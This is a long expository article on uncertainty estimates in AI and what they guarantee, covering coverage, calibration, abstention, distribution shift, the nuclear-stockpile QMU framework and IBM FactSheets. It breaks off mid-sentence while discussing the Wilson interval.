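# Uncertainty estimates as a requirement for trusted and safe AI, and what their bounds guarantee

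## What an uncertainty bound says

An uncertainty bound is a reported range or probability limit on how far a model's output, or its measured performance, may lie from the truth. A forecast of "six days in hospital, probably between two and ten" and an accuracy score of "90%, give or take two points" both include one. Scientists have long expected each other to report such figures. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024), from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, describes a measurement without a stated uncertainty as incomplete. In artificial intelligence, reporting uncertainty has become a condition of trust. *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves* (Navrátil, Elder and colleagues, 2021), an IBM Research paper on comparing prediction intervals, opens by calling the ability to quantify a model's uncertainty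 one of the fundamental requirements in "trusted, safe, and actionable AI". On a plain reading of that phrase, a trusted system needs bounds that hold as often as its makers state, a safe one needs bounds that hold in the cases where an error would hurt somebody, and an actionable one needs bounds narrow enough to change what a person does.

A bound can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It may hold exactly as often as its makers state and still fail for the patients most at risk, or be too wide to use.

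### One case, or the whole record

Prediction intervals and confidence intervals are written the same way, as a range with a percentage. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the true value for one new case with a stated frequency, such as 90%. A *confidence interval* is a range for a fixed quantity, such as an average or a model's accuracy, computed by a procedure that captures that quantity in a stated share of repeated samples.

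Suppose a hospital records 400 hip operations. The stays average 6 days with a standard deviation of 2 days, and roughly follow a bell curve. The 95% confidence interval for the average stay is 6 ± 1.96 × 2/√400, or 5.8 to 6.2 days. The 95% prediction interval for the next patient's stay is wider, at 6 ± 1.96 × 2 × √(1 + 1/400), or about 2.1 to 9.9 days. After 40,000 operations, the first range shrinks to between 5.98 and 6.02 days, while the second barely changes. A patient who mistook the first range for the second would expect to stay about six days but could stay nine.

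Introductory courses teach the difference. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, separates the average response at a given input from the likely value of one new response. Specialists still confuse the two. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020), a review of how to communicate uncertainty, gives the example of a model that predicts 943 ± 10 crimes in a city, and calls the ± 10 a 95% confidence interval. A range for a count that nobody has yet observed is a prediction interval. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) describes the distinction between uncertainty about inferred quantities and uncertainty about future observations as "often conflated".

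A bound on a model's measured performance is a kind of confidence interval. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right, a standard 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. The interval does not show which 100 answers were wrong. Its width also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, which needs a wider interval.

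*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies a tool named CRASH to a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury. The tool estimates the patient's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval is a range for this patient's risk, and it reflects how much the estimate might have changed if the developers had drawn a different sample of patients. The outcome itself will be either good or bad. A narrower interval of 0.58 to 0.60 would show that the estimate was very stable, but the family would be almost as uncertain about what will happen.

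### Ignorance and chance

The hip operations also show two sources of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or better theory could reduce it. The doubt about the average stay was epistemic, and it shrank as more records were collected. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from variation in the outcome itself, like the spread of individual stays, and remains however much data anyone gathers on the same inputs. In Bhatt and colleagues' example of breast cancer diagnosis, an unreliable clinical test adds aleatoric uncertainty, which a better test might reduce but more results from the same test would not. A shortage of young patients in the training data adds epistemic uncertainty about young patients.

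The border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model. A die roll is random to a gambler but, as Haußmann and colleagues point out, deterministic to anyone with enough microscopic information about the throw. (In standard quantum mechanics, by contrast, no finer description would remove the chance from radioactive decay.) The definitions in use also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and give a small example on which they disagree. A learner has narrowed the probability of an event to two candidates, 0 and 1. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree would put it at its maximum, while those who go by how many plausible models remain would put it close to zero. A report of "low epistemic uncertainty" therefore means little unless its author names the measure.

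More of the same data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty, even though this kind of uncertainty is called reducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example that has two regions. All the training cases come from the first region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The model has to predict in the second region, where every label equals the same hidden bit, either 0 or 1. The uncertainty there is epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. A billion more cases from the first region would not reduce it, because they carry no information about the bit, but one case from the second region would remove it entirely. The example is extreme, but in practice, records of common cases may teach a model very little about rare ones.

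### Coverage, and whom it leaves out

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the reported interval or set. Navrátil and colleagues use its complement, the miss rate. *Marginal coverage* is the average over all cases, while *conditional coverage* is the coverage for a particular kind of case. Most of the available guarantees are for marginal coverage.

A hospital's model might give 1,000 patients 90% prediction intervals for length of stay. Among the 900 routine patients, the intervals contain the true stay for 855, or 95%. Among the 100 patients with rare conditions, they contain it for only 45, or 45%. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but a doctor who relies on that figure to plan the discharge of a patient with a rare condition is using an interval that is wrong more often than right. Chance variation in a small group cannot account for the shortfall, since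 a 95% confidence interval for coverage among these patients runs from roughly 35% to 55%.

The arithmetic permits worse. A 90% target allows 100 misses in 1,000, and all of them could fall on the hundred rare patients. In general, let α be the overall miss rate and π the group's share of all patients. The group's own miss rate can then reach α/π, if that is below 1, so its coverage can fall short of the target by as much as

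α/π − α = α(1 − π)/π.

A good average can hide a larger coverage shortfall in a smaller group. With α = 0.1, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients (π = 0.1) can fall 90 percentage points below the 90% target, which means no coverage at all. For a group that makes up half the patients, the shortfall is at most ten points.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) state the same limit and look for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used two cohorts of patients and two forecasting models. For each of nine attributes, from genes to dementia ratings, they chose one group to audit before looking at coverage, picking the group at highest risk wherever the attribute had a known direction of risk. Overall coverage always met its target, but in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target, intervals set by a standard method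 fell short for the chosen group. The gaps were mostly much smaller than the one in the invented hospital, averaging 6.1 percentage points for groups at high clinical risk and zero for groups defined by sex, age, education or race. Setting a separate margin for each group can make coverage worse when a group is small. For carriers of two copies of a risk gene, in one cohort with a 90% target, it cut coverage from 87% to 56% because there were too few such patients to set a margin from.

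A doctor would prefer a guarantee for the individual patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that average coverage is not enough for many practical uses, but note that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise.

### When tomorrow's patients differ

Even the average guarantee needs a mild assumption called *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the data carries no information. A new case is then as likely as any earlier one to hold any given rank. For example, if nine past stays and one new stay are exchangeable, the new one has a one in ten chance of being the longest (ties aside), so the bound "no longer than the longest of the last nine" holds with 90% probability. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution of stays.

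This guarantee can fail under *distribution shift*, when the data a model is used on differ from the data on which it was built or tested. If the hospital becomes a referral centre and rare patients rise from 10% to 30% of admissions, overall coverage drops to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 80%, even though the same model does no worse on either group.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found both kinds of failure with real tissue images. They trained classifiers to recognise tumours on images from three clinics and applied conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out cases to turn a model's outputs into sets with a stated coverage. Coverage held on new images from the same clinics, but failed on images from two other clinics and when the team changed only the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue. Recalibrating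 the procedure on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage, but every new site would need its own labelled images. Staff also can't count on a warning, because whether an uncertainty estimate grows under shift depends on the method, as Haußmann and colleagues observe.

### Calibrated and useless

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration alone is not enough, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, because a model that always returns the overall frequency of each outcome is perfectly calibrated but useless.

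Suppose 100 of 1,000 discharged patients will return to hospital within a month. One forecaster gives every patient a 10% chance of returning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a nurse with time to phone 200 patients decide whom to call. A second forecaster gives 200 patients a 40% chance, and 80 of them return. The other 800 get a 2.5% chance, and 20 of them return. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they identify 200 higher-risk patients for the nurse to call. A calibration check can't distinguish the two forecasters, but the Brier score can. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a return, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.09 and the second scores 0.0675.

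Coverage has the same weakness. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways for a classifier with two possible answers, such as benign and malignant, to reach 90% coverage. It can give a single correct answer in 80% of cases, a single wrong answer in 10%, and both answers in the remaining 10%. Or it can give both answers in 90% of cases and a single wrong answer in the other 10%, which means it is wrong whenever it gives a single answer.

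This matters for *abstention*, in which a system declines to answer, or passes the case to a person, when its uncertainty is too high. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that calls in a doctor whenever it puts its own chance of error above 0.05. An underconfident tool wastes the doctor's time, and an overconfident one acts on predictions it should have handed over. Calibration is necessary here but not sufficient. Under the same rule, with "will not return" as the default answer, the first forecaster passes all 1,000 patients to the doctor, while the second settles 800 and passes on 200. Some researchers have had conformal classifiers answer only when the set contains a single label. Mehrtens and colleagues object that the coverage guarantee does not control accuracy in those cases, and recommend methods designed for selective answering instead.

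### Three questions for any bound

In many of these examples, someone computes an uncertainty for one object and uses it to support a conclusion about another. Trivedi and Nord (2025) call this error "construct drift" in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*. To avoid it, they propose asking what the object of any uncertainty statement is, what makes the statement legitimate, and which decisions or claims it should support.

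To interpret an uncertainty bound, a reader needs to know what it bounds, what assumptions it rests on, and what a *downstream user* may conclude from it. A downstream user is anyone who acts on a model's output without having built the model, such as a doctor, a developer or another program. The hospital's intervals bound one patient's length of stay. They rest on the assumption that new patients are exchangeable with those on whom the hospital set the intervals. The doctor may conclude that, across the whole intake, about nine in ten intervals will contain the patient's actual length of stay, but needs the breakdown by group before concluding anything about a patient from a rare group.

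## From nuclear weapons assessment to medical AI: the argument for the requirement

The case for requiring uncertainty estimates draws on engineering safety, nuclear weapons assessment and medicine, and its advocates seldom set out all the steps in one place. Put together, the steps form an argument with four premises:

1. A system is safe only to the extent that people have reduced both the risk of serious harm and their epistemic uncertainty about it.
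2. Training a model to minimise its average error reduces the risk but leaves out much of the epistemic uncertainty.
3. Users who know which outputs are uncertain can act before an error does harm, for instance by passing the case to a doctor.
4. Existing methods can pick out the uncertain outputs well enough, even in the unfamiliar cases where harm is most likely.

Therefore, an AI system whose errors could seriously harm people should report how uncertain its outputs are.

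Premise 4 is the hardest to defend, because an unfamiliar case is one on which nobody has tested the estimates.

### Why a low probability of harm is not enough

The definition of safety in premise 1 comes from the philosophy of engineering. Decision theorists speak of *risk* when people know the probabilities of the outcomes, and of *uncertainty* when they don't. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, illustrates the difference with a bet at roulette and a choice between two dinner parties, and argues that engineers have to deal with both risk and uncertainty. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the largest load it will meet. Engineers can include some of the reasons for this reserve, such as variation in the strength of steel, in a probability calculation. They can't include the possibility that the theory of how the bridge might fail is wrong, that the bridge will fail in a way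 nobody has thought of, or that the designer made a mistake.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The builder calculates that the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, sort 24 principles of safety engineering into four categories and use the distinction between risk and uncertainty to explain them. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applies their approach to AI and defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. IBM's FactSheets later adopted this definition. An event counts as harmful only if its severity passes some threshold, so a video service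 picking the wrong compression level is not a safety issue.

Some decision theorists would reject the premise because they think probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Varshney mentions this view but keeps the distinction. One reason to keep it, given by Hansson, is that a calculation can hardly correct for the possibility that it is wrong. A reported uncertainty is also the output of a calculation, so the same reason counts against relying on it too heavily.

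### What average error leaves out

In machine learning, the *risk* of a model h is its expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx.

Here L is the loss, a penalty for predicting h(x) when the truth is y, and f gives the probability density of each combination of input and true answer. Nobody knows f, so developers minimise the average loss on m training cases instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

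With enough cases, this average comes close to the true risk, provided the cases come from f. Varshney points out that they may not, and the formula would not reveal such a distribution shift.

Even a fair sample can contain very few cases from large regions of the input space. If ten of 10,000 training cases are patients with a rare condition, getting all ten wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the model's average error rate. If the data include no such patients, errors on them don't affect that average, and the model's predictions for them depend on its *inductive bias*, the built-in assumptions it uses to extend patterns beyond the data.

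Average error rates are also less reassuring to someone who uses a model only a few times. A model with a true error rate of 5% has about a 7.5% chance of making three or more errors on its next 20 patients. Varshney counts this uncertainty among those that matter for safety, although most of it is aleatoric. A separate problem is that a typical loss function measures the distance between prediction and truth, so it penalizes a missed infection in a newborn the same as one in a healthy adult.

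Varshney finds these problems concentrated where errors do the most harm. In medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, the consequences are serious, the training data may not be representative, and the model often makes few predictions. A web portal that chooses news stories can test its model on billions of clicks, and little depends on any one of them. This contrast supports premise 2 for high-stakes uses but gives little reason to require uncertainty estimates everywhere. Some newer systems don't fit either group, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions for millions of people, which has the scale of the web portal and the stakes of diagnosis.

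### Reducing uncertainty without reporting it

The definition of safety requires reducing uncertainty, but the argument concludes that uncertainty must be reported. Varshney's four strategies show that a maker could do a great deal to reduce uncertainty without reporting any of it.

*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard altogether, such as by building an airship without hydrogen. For machine learning, Varshney suggests using models that people can read and removing inputs that don't cause the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives an example from IBM, where a team predicted which employees would resign within six months. Because the team insisted on a model made of readable rules, they discovered that some useful predictors reflected contracts that obliged people to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company, a pattern that would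 not continue.

*Safety reserves* are the equivalent of the bridge's extra strength. Let θ stand for whatever the developer doesn't know, such as next year's mix of patients, and let R*(θ) be the lowest risk that any model could achieve if θ were known. The developer then looks for the model that minimises

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

Suppose next year's patients could either resemble this year's or be much older. Model A would err in 4% of cases with this year's mix, the lowest rate any model could achieve, but in 20% with the older mix, where 8% is achievable. Model B would err in 6% and 11% of cases, respectively. Training on this year's data favours A, even though its error rate could be 12 percentage points above the lowest achievable. The reserve favours B, for which that gap is at most 3 points.

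*Procedural safeguards* are measures around the system, such as audits, staff training, posted warnings and open data. Like inherently safe design and safety reserves, they can work without giving the user an uncertainty estimate.

*Safe fail* means that a system remains safe when it can't do its job, as an electrical fuse does. In machine learning this is abstention, which does need some signal of when to abstain, but that signal can stay inside the system. In the IBM project, one employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data contained nobody similar. The team's solution for such rare cases was manual inspection, which requires someone to notice that a case is rare but doesn't require a probability of error.

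Advocates of reporting can fairly reply that the maker can't know every user's circumstances. A well-staffed hospital might want a doctor to review any case with at least a 2% chance of error, while a rural clinic might only manage to review those above 20%. If the system reports the number, each can choose its own threshold instead of accepting a hidden one. Hansson makes the related point that reducing uncertainty, though strictly a goal about knowledge, lets people make better decisions about risk. Premise 3 therefore holds where a downstream user has the time and means to act on the figure, and in those settings reporting is one safety measure among several.

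### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

Advocates also need evidence that uncertainty estimates can support grave decisions when direct tests are impossible. In *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making*, Begoli, Bhattacharya and Kusnezov (2019) point to nuclear stockpile stewardship, the programme by which the United States maintains its nuclear weapons without exploding them. They want medical AI to develop an equally formal discipline for quantifying uncertainty. The three worked at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos national laboratories and at the US Department of Energy, which oversees both. Begoli told Oak Ridge National Laboratory in an interview that a secondary aim of the paper was to suggest leading roles for the department and its laboratories.

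The United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. In 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, or QMU. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported in 2006 that the government's nuclear security agency had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying the weapons.

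The National Academies' *Overview* of the framework, part of a review that Congress requested, gives an unclassified example. A detonator needs about 100 volts to fire, and tests show that this threshold varies by no more than 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin M and the total uncertainty U are therefore

M = 150 − 100 = 50 volts, U = 10 + 5 = 15 volts, and M/U = 50/15 ≈ 3.3.

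Even with the lowest supply (140 volts) and the highest threshold (105 volts), the detonator would have 35 volts to spare. A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence, while a ratio close to 1 or below it needs careful examination. A warhead must pass many such "performance gates" in sequence. Where only a nuclear test could check a gate directly, scientists estimate M and U from simulations, smaller experiments, records of old explosions and expert judgement.

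However, the same ratio can correspond to different failure rates. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a later chapter of the review, the laboratories had no common rule for whether U meant one standard deviation or two. Suppose the detonator's margin fell to 15 volts, making the ratio 1, and both voltages vary independently along bell curves. If the 10 and 5 volts are each one standard deviation, the detonator fails about 9% of the time. If they are each two, it fails about 0.4% of the time.

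A figure of 90% can be just as ambiguous. The National Academies describe an imaginary stockpile in which loose manufacturing causes one device in ten to fail. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In another imaginary stockpile, the devices are practically identical, and scientists are 90% confident that all of them work. A spare is useless there, because if one device fails, they all fail. The uncertainty is aleatoric in the first stockpile and epistemic in the second. The same distinction applies in medicine, where a second AI model offers little protection if it fails on the same cases as the first.

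Estimating U was difficult too. The simulations represented some physical processes crudely and omitted others. Scientists lacked a detailed understanding of the physics, so they adjusted four "knobs" in the simulations to match the old test data. A senior manager at Sandia National Laboratories described uncertainty quantification at that stage as a goal, "not a reality". The National Academies still judged the framework sound and valuable as an aid to expert judgement.

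It is still in use. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), an unclassified summary by a group of scientists who advise the US government, treats the effect of ageing plutonium on margins and uncertainties as essential information for annual certification. The group expects updated assessments for each weapon system by the 2030 fiscal year. The group also calls some statistical analyses of historical data "difficult, and risky", and asks for rigorous outside review.

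Nuclear stockpile assessment shows that institutions can base serious decisions on explicit uncertainty estimates. It is much weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because nobody has checked them against a full nuclear explosion since 1992.

Medical AI also lacks the kind of theory that weapons scientists have. When the interviewer asked what was hardest about bringing uncertainty quantification to medical AI, Begoli answered, "The absence of theory." Nuclear physics has well-understood mathematics that scientists can use to reason about conditions nobody has tested or observed, although the National Academies found no clear way to estimate a simulation's error for an experiment that hasn't been done. An AI model learns from data, and no exact theory specifies how it should reach a decision, so a medical model has no comparable equations for a kind of patient missing from that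 data.

Hospitals have outcome data that the weapons laboratories lack. A hospital can compare 10,000 predictions with what later happened to the patients. Such records can establish calibration and coverage without a theory of disease, but only for patients like those in the records.

### A model that can answer "I don't know"

Doctors consult colleagues about unusual patients. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argue that medical AI needs a similar ability to abstain by answering "I don't know", so that a person can take a second look or order more tests. They observe that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining.

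One way to build such a mechanism is to assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer and α to an abstention. If the chance of error is p, the expected penalty for answering is p, so the system should answer when p is less than α. With α = 0.1, it answers only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The rule works only if the system has the right p, and the medical argument treats two different quantities as one. Kompa and colleagues resampled a heart disease dataset 1,000 times and trained a model on each version. Patient 1's estimated risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models, and patient 2's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Kompa and colleagues suggest flagging patient 2, whose estimate is less stable. But if the risk estimates are right, a prediction of heart disease would be wrong with probability 45% for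 patient 1 and 35% for patient 2. Under the rule with α = 0.4, the system would refer patient 1 to the doctor and answer for patient 2, the opposite choice. A hospital that asks for "the model's uncertainty" has to decide whether it wants warnings about unstable estimates or about outcomes that are hard to predict.

A system that abstains should also hand over the cases it would get wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every error. If a model is right in 90% of cases, perfect ranking would let it answer that 90% without a mistake and hand over the rest. Real systems fall short, and calibration does little to help because the common methods rescale confidence scores without changing their order. If a doctor has time to review the 100 least confident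 cases in 1,000, recalibration will usually leave that list unchanged. Recalibration matters more when the system uses a fixed confidence threshold, because it then affects how many cases the doctor receives.

A model that abstains when its confidence is low can also have a guaranteed limit on its error rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that chooses the confidence threshold and guarantees such a limit for the cases the model answers. The limit comes from a binomial confidence interval. For example, if 1,000 held-out cases pass a threshold fixed in advance and five of the answers are wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is just over 1%. Like the coverage guarantees, this limit applies to the answered cases as a whole, not to any one patient, and it holds only while new patients resemble the held-out ones.

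### Where the training data run out

A confidence score is often least meaningful in the cases that most need a warning. A classifier is usually least confident near its *decision boundary*, where it switches from one answer to another, and more confident further away. Varshney accepts this where there are many training cases. Where there are none, inductive bias alone may determine where the boundary lies, and distance from it is "fairly meaningless".

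Suppose a model has learned from patients aged 40 to 80 that the log-odds of a disease are 0.2 × (age − 60). It gives a 62-year-old a 60% chance of the disease and a 40-year-old about 2%. For a 20-year-old it gives 0.03%, a more confident prediction than for anybody in the training data, although that data included nobody so young. If a separate form of the disease strikes young adults, the doctor is falsely reassured and gets no warning that the model is extrapolating.

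More complex models have the same problem. In an example from VUMC News (Vanderbilt University Medical Center), a neural network trained to tell African mammals apart may confidently label a South American jaguar a leopard. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) explains that a standard classifier has to divide a total probability of one among the available answers. A classifier that reads handwritten zip codes therefore can't answer "none of the above", even if the image shows a squashed bug. Developers can't easily add that option, because they lack data representing everything it would have to cover.

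An obvious remedy is to measure how close a new case is to the training data. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) calls knowing when to trust a prediction "critical for safely using AI" and proposes a *trust score* based on such distances. The method first sets aside outlying training cases, then divides the new case's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. If those distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3, and a higher score means more trust. In the paper's experiments, the score consistently identified correct and incorrect answers better than the classifier's own confidence did. The paper also proves, under mild assumptions, that when the score is high, the classifier is likely to agree with the best possible classifier. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since even the best possible classifier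 will err on ambiguous cases.

The advantage has not held in general. *ShiftGuard* reports that, in large comparisons on image classifiers, simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat once the classifiers are well trained. Because the trust score is a ratio, it also ignores absolute distance, so distances of 60 and 20 give the same score as 6 and 2.

Kompa and colleagues expect a properly calibrated model to report high uncertainty when a patient's values lie outside the range of the training data. Calibration on past cases doesn't ensure this. Rudner and Toner are more cautious, although they too want systems that "know what they don't know". They give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive in San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston. Engineers who expect the snow can prepare for it, but nobody can list every such surprise. They discuss four families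 of methods:

- Developers can train a model to be uncertain on selected unfamiliar inputs, but they can't select every kind.
- They can train several models and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, but the models may all give the same wrong answer.
- Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, but not under distribution shift.
- Exact Bayesian inference, which would update probabilities for every parameter of the model, requires too much computation for modern neural networks, and approximations lose the guarantee.

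Rudner and Toner still think that such methods improve uncertainty estimates in most settings and can add a layer of safety. This supports premise 4 for familiar cases, but they also hold that nobody can verify in advance how well a system will estimate its uncertainty under new conditions, which contradicts the premise for unfamiliar cases.

An imperfect warning is usually better than none, unless people drop other protections because of it. Rudner and Toner warn against this false confidence, and Hansson's account of the *Titanic* shows how it can arise. The ship could float with four of its sixteen watertight compartments flooded, so people believed it unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. For AI, Varshney recommends that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features, whatever the confidence score. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that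 this requires enough time for a person to step in. A system that acts within milliseconds needs a way to stop safely by itself.

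## IBM's FactSheets and Google's model cards

Users of an AI system mostly learn how uncertain it is from the company that built it, if they learn it at all. Two groups of researchers proposed standard documents for telling them. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), at IBM Research, proposed a form for AI services in *FactSheets*. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), mostly at Google, proposed one for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The Google group asked for error bars on a model's measured performance, but neither group asked for a range around each prediction.

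### A declaration from the supplier

The IBM group took the idea for FactSheets from the *supplier's declaration of conformity*, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard or regulation. Makers of telecommunications and transport equipment use such declarations. The supplier runs the tests itself and often issues the declaration voluntarily, whereas certification requires an outside body to test the product. In the United States, manufacturers can vouch for many consumer products themselves, but an accepted laboratory must test anything made for children.

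Arnold and colleagues wanted something similar for AI services, meaning functions that customers call over the internet, such as one that turns speech into text. Their list has five groups of questions:

- *Statement of purpose* covers who the supplier is, what the service does and what customers should use it for.
- *Basic performance* covers the test data, the method and the results, and whether outsiders can repeat the tests.
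- *Safety* covers bias, explanations and what happens when the data change.
- *Security* covers attacks, misuse and the handling of users' data.
- *Lineage* covers the training data and how and when the supplier trained the models.

A declaration of conformity needs a standard, and AI had hardly any. Arnold and colleagues point out that suppliers chose their own measures of error and ways of estimating them. Without common rules, two accurate FactSheets can be impossible to compare. The researchers wanted such rules so that a supplier couldn't choose test conditions that made its service look better.

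Arnold and colleagues argue for disclosure on economic grounds. Suppliers know far more about a service than buyers do, and that gap can create what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Suppose half the services on sale are worth $100 a month to a customer and half are worth $40, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will pay about $70. If a good service costs $80 a month to run, its supplier withdraws, and only the bad ones are left. A supplier who can show that its service is good can charge more for it, so Arnold and colleagues expected companies to publish FactSheets voluntarily at first. They expected pressure from customers and competitors to then spread the practice, much as energy labels spread on household appliances. They thought third-party certification might follow where the stakes were highest. They also cite the objection that voluntary schemes shouldn't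 stand in the way of legislation.

The theory gives a good reason to publish intervals, although the IBM group doesn't make it explicit. Suppose one supplier reports 2 errors in 100 test cases and another reports 250 in 10,000. On a sheet with no intervals, the first looks better, with an error rate of 2.0% against 2.5%. The 95% intervals run from about 0.6% to 7.0% for the first supplier and from 2.2% to 2.8% for the second. If many suppliers test on small samples, the one with the best score on the market will often be the luckiest, and buyers will pay extra for its system because of a chance result.

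### The question about bounds

Navrátil and colleagues, also at IBM, cite the FactSheets paper for the requirement that a trusted and safe AI system quantify its uncertainty. The paper supports that aim, since it adopts Varshney's definition of safety, which includes reducing epistemic uncertainty. In it, Arnold and colleagues consider the main epistemic uncertainty to be an unknown mismatch between the training data and the data the model should have learned from.

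They recommend readable models, tests for distribution shift and results broken down by age, region or gender. Like Varshney's strategies, these steps can reduce uncertainty, but they don't give a range for any output. The question list never mentions prediction or confidence intervals.

The nearest item is "Are there any performance guarantees/bounds?" It appears under "concept drift", which covers changes in the data over time, as a follow-up to a question about whether the system updates itself on new data. In that context, it seems to be about whether the supplier promises a minimum level of performance while the service changes. A supplier could answer by promising at least 95% accuracy or a refund, without estimating the uncertainty of any individual output.

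Another question under the same heading comes closer to what Navrátil and colleagues need. The question is whether the service can check for differences between training data and usage data, and whether it alerts the user to them. This alert would at least warn a customer that the service was handling data unlike the data it was trained on.

Suppliers can also decline to answer. The list accepts "N/A" and "Proprietary" as answers in its first group of questions, and one of the two sample FactSheets uses "Proprietary" in later groups as well. Arnold and colleagues had reason to allow this, since a company that detects insurance fraud can hardly publish its method. However, publishing an error rate reveals much less than publishing an algorithm, and adding an interval around the rate reveals almost nothing more.

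### A fingerprint lock, filled in

Both sample FactSheets describe fictional services, and Arnold and colleagues expected real suppliers to answer in much more detail. Still, the samples show how easily a supplier can complete the form while saying little about uncertainty.

The first service verifies fingerprints. A lock manufacturer sells an entry system to call centres, where an employee types a seven-digit number and puts a finger on an optical sensor. The service compares the image with the one on file. If they match, it returns a 1 and the door opens. This yes-or-no output doesn't distinguish a clear match from a marginal one, so the lock can't require a second scan only when the first was doubtful.

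Under test results, the supplier reports an *equal error rate* of 3.7%. Stricter matching settings let in fewer impostors but shut out more employees, and the equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both kinds of mistake are equally common. At that setting, about 37 of every 1,000 genuine attempts fail, and about 37 of every 1,000 impostor attempts succeed. The supplier also reports that holding false matches to 1% means rejecting 6.0% of genuine attempts, and that allowing no false matches in the test means rejecting 12.4%. It lists a measure for a false match rate of 0.1% but doesn't report the result, which must lie between 6.0% and 12.4%. More seriously for the lock manufacturer, the FactSheet doesn't give the setting that the live service uses, so the buyer can't tell which of these error rates applies to the door.

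The supplier doesn't answer the question about bounds. Its reply to that group of questions describes a plan to retrain the next version on customers' images. The supplier lists its method for monitoring drift as "Proprietary" and the change in performance over time as confidential. The service can't check whether a customer's data differ from the training data.

The second sample describes a service that detects and forecasts trends on social media, where prediction intervals would be natural. The supplier names several measures of forecast error and refers readers to its yearly reports. The only figure it gives under test results is a maximum response time of two seconds. It answers "N/A" to the group of questions that includes the one about bounds.

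### The missing interval

The fingerprint FactSheet gives no interval, but a reader can calculate one from the size of the test. The supplier used a public database from a 2002 fingerprint competition but doesn't give the number of comparisons. The test set most likely held 100 fingers with eight images each. The small open part of the same database has ten fingers with eight images each, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Simulated Overlapped Fingerprint Database*, which reuses it. BioLab, the laboratory behind the competition, lists a later benchmark with 280 genuine and 45 impostor attempts. Ten fingers with eight images each would produce those numbers, since eight images make 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs per finger and ten fingers make 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs of different fingers. Under the same scheme, 100 fingers would give 2,800 genuine and 4,950 impostor comparisons.

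Take the 3.7% as a rate of false rejections at a fixed setting. (In fact the setting itself depends on the test data, which adds some uncertainty.) For low error rates, a standard choice is the Wilson interval,

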